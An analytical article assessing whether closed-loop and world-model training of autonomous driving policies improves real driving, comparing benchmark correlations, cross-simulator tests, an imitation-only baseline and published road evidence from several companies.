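The gains from closed-loop practice carry over to other simulators, but the published road evidence doesn't show that they make a car safer. That evidence consists of usage figures, a comparison of six policy versions and testers' impressions. Something other than closed-loop practice could well explain good scores, too. A 68-million-parameter policy, which its makers say they trained purely by imitation, does about as well in several simulators as one that practised in a closed loop.

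### Testing a policy where it trained

Suppose a world model shows every sideways movement of the car at 80% of its true size. A policy that needs to move the car 50 centimetres to reach the lane centre learns to steer for 62.5 centimetres, because that movement appears as 50 centimetres in the generated video. It gets a perfect score when tested in the same world model, but overshoots by 12.5 centimetres on a real road. These figures are invented, but comma.ai measured an error of this kind in its own world model.

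The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a model that trains a policy "cannot by itself certify it", because training has already optimised the policy against the errors that the test should detect. New test scenes don't help if the model makes the same error in all of them. Tests differ in how much they share with the training:

| Policy | Where it practised | Where its developers tested it | What the two shared |
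|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's policy | Video world model | New scenes in the same world model | Image generator and traffic |
| RAD | 3DGS reconstructions | New 3DGS reconstructions | Rendering method and replayed traffic |
| CLEAR | CARLA | Bench2Drive and longest6 v2 | The simulator |
| DreamerAD | Latent world model | NAVSIM | The scoring rules |
| GigaFlow | Its own render-free simulator | CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax | Only the use of exact positions |
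| comma.ai's policy | Video world model | MetaDrive | No part of the simulator |
| Gigapixel | Box world | HUGSIM | No part of the simulator |

The last three rows are the best evidence that closed-loop practice transfers. Of these, only GigaFlow used reinforcement learning, and its policy receives exact positions. The other two policies drive from camera images, but they learned by imitating corrections to their own mistakes. The evidence of transfer is much weaker for reinforcement learning on camera images.

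An independent test needs images from a source that the policy didn't train on, traffic that follows different rules, and a score that wasn't used as the reward. It should also compare the same policy before and after the training being tested, which Xiaomi's experiment did not do.

Developers can also overfit a test by trying many versions and keeping the best. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from the research group KE:SAI, describes a challenge that limits this. KE:SAI runs it in AlpaSim with NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab. Teams submit a packaged policy, and the organisers run it on thousands of private scenes from ten countries. Every team gets the same number of official attempts. The policy must fit in 16 GiB of GPU memory and aim for ten plans a second, whereas NAVSIM sets no such limits. But a policy trained in AlpaSim still has an advantage, because the private scenes use the same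 kind of rendering.

Even a good learned simulator can give scores that are too high. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared imitation-trained robot policies on four tasks, each from 20 starting positions, in a learned simulator and in reality. The simulated scores correlated strongly with the real ones but were slightly higher. Such scores are good enough for choosing between two policies when one is much better, but not for predicting how often either will fail.

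### Does a good NAVSIM score predict good driving?

Distance from the human's recorded path is a poor measure of driving quality. KE:SAI gives an example in which the human drives at 100 km/h. A plan that slows to 70 km/h and stays in its lane is 18.75 metres from the recording on average, while a plan that swerves off the road at full speed is 0.90 metres from it.

NAVSIM's score avoids this problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The team works at Bosch, which also developed IRL-VLA.

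| Planner | NAVSIM PDMS | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A similar comparison of seven planners found no significant relationship for distance from the human's path. Much of the 0.90 correlation comes from the weakest planners, which rank lowest on both benchmarks. Among the five planners with the highest PDMS, the correlation falls to 0.6, and that figure is very uncertain because the sample is so small. Most reinforcement learning results on NAVSIM are gains of one to three points in this upper range, where PDMS is least informative about interactive driving.

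The progress term predicted the Bench2Drive score better than the collision term did, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. Seven of the eight planners had collision terms between 97.8 and 98.6, and with so little variation, the weaker correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less.

SafeDrive has the best collision term, 99.5, but ranks only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the scoring protocol they say they used reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit. The choice of protocol also affects scores considerably, as Hydra-NeXt scores 73.9 under this protocol and 65.9 under an older one that penalises slow driving.

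The comparison is also probably better evidence about designs than about trained policies. According to KE:SAI, open driving models typically either target one benchmark or use separately tuned weights for each. A planner that does well on both benchmarks may therefore be two networks with the same architecture. Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo study in which open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failure rates within one family of models as data and compute grew, but not across different architectures.

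Individual scoring terms can stop measuring what they were meant to measure when they are reused in another benchmark. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that Bench2Drive's comfort thresholds came from expert driving sampled ten times a second, and that earlier studies had not examined whether they still measure comfort in a closed loop.

### The same weights on four benchmarks

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of separate weights by running each model unchanged on several benchmarks. Their team, at Southeast University in China, is different from the RAD team. They conclude that NAVSIM scores reflect closed-loop driving ability "only weakly". Their own policy, also called Lao Siji, started from the model that comma.ai ships in openpilot. All scores in the table are out of 100. Odyssey is a closed-loop benchmark with long routes through reconstructed streets.

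| Policy | Trained on AlpaSim's scenes | NAVSIM EPDMS | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | No | 89.2 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 13.6 |
| DrivoR | No | 90.1 | 34.9 | 32.2 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 91.7 | 33.1 | 46.1 | 36.2 |
| openpilot as shipped | No | 80.5 | 37.7 | 18.2 | 11.2 |
| KE:SAI's policy | Yes | 88.6 | 77.4 | 45.7 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 88.7 | 90.7 | 46.0 | 49.4 |

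AutoVLA, DrivoR and WA-JEPA rank in the same order on NAVSIM, HUGSIM and Odyssey, and in almost the same order on AlpaSim. The rankings differ mainly for the last two policies, which are below all three of these planners on NAVSIM but lead on AlpaSim and Odyssey and share first place on HUGSIM.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their AlpaSim scores partly reflect familiarity with that benchmark. HUGSIM is a fairer comparison because neither policy trained on it, and they clearly beat DrivoR and AutoVLA there. NAVSIM therefore seems to miss something, but it is hard to tell how much from six models, and the team deliberately computed no rank statistic. KE:SAI's policy also receives points along the recorded route in the closed-loop tests, which makes its task easier.

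These results are consistent with the correlation of 0.90. NAVSIM can separate weak planners from strong ones but is much less reliable at ranking the strong ones. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends testing on at least one benchmark built from real recordings and one closed-loop benchmark with reactive traffic.

#### What practice in AlpaSim fixed

Lao Siji starts from the openpilot model, which can keep its lane and follow a car but can't turn at junctions because it has no route input. Gao and colleagues added this input and trained the model offline to imitate human recordings. They then ran five rounds of closed-loop DAgger in reconstructed scenes, with a teacher that uses the map to compute a smooth path back to where a human would be in the lane. The training uses no reward or world model. It took about 36 GPU-hours and changed only 5% of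 the parameters.

The team sorted the scenes with a score of zero by cause, out of 433:

| Version | Left the road or route | At-fault front collision | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| After imitating recordings | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| After closed-loop practice | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |
| The same without the rule for the car ahead | 19 | 76 | 8 | 103 |

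Closed-loop practice removed most of the remaining steering failures but none of the front collisions. This is to be expected because the teacher never trains the policy to slow down. Avoiding the car ahead depends on openpilot's original estimate of that car's position and on a hand-written rule that uses the estimate to limit speed. When the team switched the rule off, front collisions rose from 15 to 76.

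In AlpaSim, closed-loop practice added 14 points, compared with 39 from the offline stage. For HUGSIM and Odyssey, Gao and colleagues report results only for the shipped model and the final policy, so the improvement from 18.2 to 46.0 on HUGSIM includes the effect of the offline stage. Much of that improvement came from completing more of the route, because the shipped model often stalled before the end. Odyssey is not a fully independent test, because 68 of its 100 routes use recordings that were also used in Lao Siji's training.

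The software that turns plans into movement had as large an effect as the practice did. When its plan went straight to AlpaSim's controller, Lao Siji scored 78.5, about the same as KE:SAI's policy, and the car spun out in 32 scenes. Lao Siji's 13-point lead in the table therefore comes from the speed rule and the rest of this software.

### Why good plans fail in a closed loop

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took policies trained on recordings, ran them in closed loop in MetaDrive, and identified two causes of failure. The simulator's images differ from the training images, and the training objective does not match the driving task. Training rewards the policy for a good plan in a fixed scene, but driving requires a series of decisions while other people respond.

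*BridgeSim* reports that adapting the policy to the new images largely solves the first problem. The second accounts for most of the gap, because open-loop training cannot teach the policy complex reactive behaviour. The paper also reports that many of these policies have biased estimates of how well an action will turn out in the long run. Closed-loop reinforcement learning trains this kind of estimate, whereas DAgger only supplies better actions to copy, so the finding supports reinforcement learning more than DAgger.

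*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also found a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results in photorealistic simulators for planners based on diffusion and flow matching, a related method. These planners can represent several possible manoeuvres at once, but they evidently still drift.

AlpaSim can't fully test the claim about reactive behaviour. On the track Gao and colleagues used, the other vehicles replay their recorded paths and the score doesn't account for traffic lights. High scores there are evidence of good steering and route following, but only weak evidence of good interaction with other road users.

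### How far can imitation go?

The policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) is a useful control for these results. The paper describes version 0.2 of py123d_garage, an open training recipe. The policy uses a front camera and has 68 million parameters. It trains in under a day on eight H100s, or less than 192 GPU-hours, which is about a thirtieth of what CLEAR used. KE:SAI tested the same weights on six benchmarks. In AlpaSim, the policy beat NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, even though Alpamayo 1.5 has about 150 times as many parameters and Alpamayo 1 was trained on 80,000 hours of selected driving, compared with 1,800 hours for KE:SAI's policy.

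The recipe is meant to prevent two shortcuts. If the policy receives its current speed, it can match most recorded driving by keeping that speed, but then it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. If it receives target points along the route, it can steer towards them without using the camera images, even when a point lies off the road.

Training therefore introduces these inputs gradually:

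1. The image network learns to recognise the road and other vehicles, without receiving speed or a route.
2. A diffusion planner learns to drive with the current speed as an extra input. At a fork, it has to choose a branch from the scene alone.
3. The planner receives up to three target points, while the image network stays frozen. Training drops each point 91% of the time, so about three-quarters of the examples (0.91³) contain none.

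#### Was there a closed-loop stage?

The two accounts of how py123d_garage was trained conflict. KE:SAI describes the training as pure imitation of human driving, without closed-loop fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues list the policy among those "post-trained in closed loop" and say that the organisers trained it further in AlpaSim.

They may have tested a different checkpoint. They may also have misread the role of AlpaSim's data, because KE:SAI's training set includes about seven hours of AlpaSim's reconstructed scenes. Imitating human drives on rendered images adapts a policy to the simulator's appearance, but it is still open-loop training. For version 0.2, the account from the people who trained it is more reliable.

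If that account also applies to the checkpoint that Gao and colleagues tested, a model trained only by imitation matched Lao Siji, which had closed-loop practice, on HUGSIM. It also matched Lao Siji on AlpaSim when the plan was passed straight to the controller, and it scored higher on Odyssey with the help of the route points. Reinforcement learning would then be unnecessary for reaching this level of driving. If the checkpoint did have a closed-loop stage, the comparison cannot show whether such a stage is needed.

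Either way, KE:SAI's result doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds nothing. KE:SAI claims to match the best published policies trained under the same conditions, which exclude closed-loop fine-tuning. Its lead over Alpamayo may also come partly from those seven hours of rendered scenes, since cloning on AlpaSim's images was enough to greatly improve one of OPTED's students.

The result does show that a weak starting policy can make any later training look good. A convincing test of reinforcement learning would take KE:SAI's policy, train it in a world model and compare its performance on the other benchmarks before and after that training. The code and weights are public, so other groups could run this test.

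### What happened on real roads

Comma.ai has the most road use of any policy known to have trained on generated video. It released the work in version 0.10 of openpilot, which the driver has to supervise at all times. Goff and colleagues collected about two months of data from 500 users:

| | Policy trained with reprojection | Policy trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 47,047 | 40,026 |
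| Share of driving time with the system on | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance with the system on | 48.1% | 52.5% |

These figures show that people were willing to use both versions. They don't measure safety, because they leave out crashes and how often drivers had to intervene. People used the world-model version slightly more, which could be due to better steering or to differences in roads or drivers, since the paper doesn't describe a randomised comparison. It also gives no road figures for a policy trained only on recordings, the kind that did badly in MetaDrive.

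The world-model version was on for 30% of the driving time but just over half of the distance, so the car's average speed was about 2.6 times as high with the system on as with it off. People therefore probably used it mostly on fast roads, where steering is comparatively easy. This fits the AlpaSim results, in which the shipped openpilot model failed in more than half of the scenes.

Xiaomi compared its simulator's results with road tests for six policy versions and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.84. If the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.24 to 0.99 and 0.09 to 0.98. This supports using generated video to compare policies, but it doesn't show that training a policy on such video makes it drive better on a real road.

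XPeng comes closest to claiming that the gains carry over to real roads, based on its road testers' impressions. Those impressions are hard to weigh because *X-World 1.6* gives no road measurements and doesn't specify which behaviours improved or whether the testers knew which version they were testing.

Horizon Robotics does report a road measurement for the system in *EponaX* (2026), which uses prediction differently. The network learns to predict the scene's appearance, depth and content up to 20 seconds ahead. As in WorldRFT, these predictions only shape the network's internal features, and the car runs only the planning part. Over about 240 km in Shanghai, including night driving and rain, safety drivers intervened three to five times per 100 km for safety reasons.

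That is roughly 7 to 12 interventions in total, too few to detect any but a very large improvement. If a new training method halved the rate from four per 100 km to two, a test of this length would have about five interventions instead of ten, and two equally good policies would often differ by that much by chance.

### World models for testing and for training

Companies use learned simulators for different purposes, which require different levels of accuracy. A simulator used to choose between two policies only has to give the better one a higher score. If it is used to train a policy, it also has to be accurate for the unusual actions that the policy will find and exploit during training.

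| Company | Tests policies in a learned simulator | Trains policies in one | Published road evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai | Tests in MetaDrive instead | Yes, by imitation | Share of driving with the system on |
| Xiaomi | Yes | Yes, by reinforcement learning | Comparison of six policy versions |
| XPeng | Yes | Yes, by reinforcement learning | Testers' impressions |
| NVIDIA | Yes, with OmniDreams | Not reported for OmniDreams | None for this use |
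| Baidu | Yes, with Apollo World | Not reported | Mileage of its robotaxi service, not an effect of the world model |

Xiaomi and XPeng use their world models both to train policies and to test them, so they need a second simulator or road tests to check the policies they train. XPeng also uses X-World to produce training data from ordinary internet dashcam videos by generating the views that other cameras on the car would have recorded. This gives a policy more recordings to imitate, but it isn't closed-loop training.

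Baidu presents its world model, Apollo World, mainly as a way to test driverless cars. In *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), an article from the car-industry news service Gasgoo, Baidu's chief R&D architect Wang Liang calls it an "examiner" for these cars. Wang criticizes older simulators because their other vehicles only replay a recording, so a test becomes invalid as soon as a new policy departs from the recorded drive.

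Baidu has a strong financial reason to test in simulation. According to Yang Ze, who leads its world-model team, each new version of the driving model goes through more than 700,000 km of road testing with a safety driver, and Baidu releases it to passengers only if no dangerous situation occurs. Even 700,000 km without a dangerous event would show, with 95% confidence, only that such events happen less than once every 230,000 km or so.

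A simulator could replace such a test only if it reproduced the true frequency of very rare events. A simulator that ranks policies correctly but scores them all a little too high, like the robot simulator described earlier, could help Baidu decide which version to test on the road, but Baidu would still have to drive the final 700,000 km on real roads.
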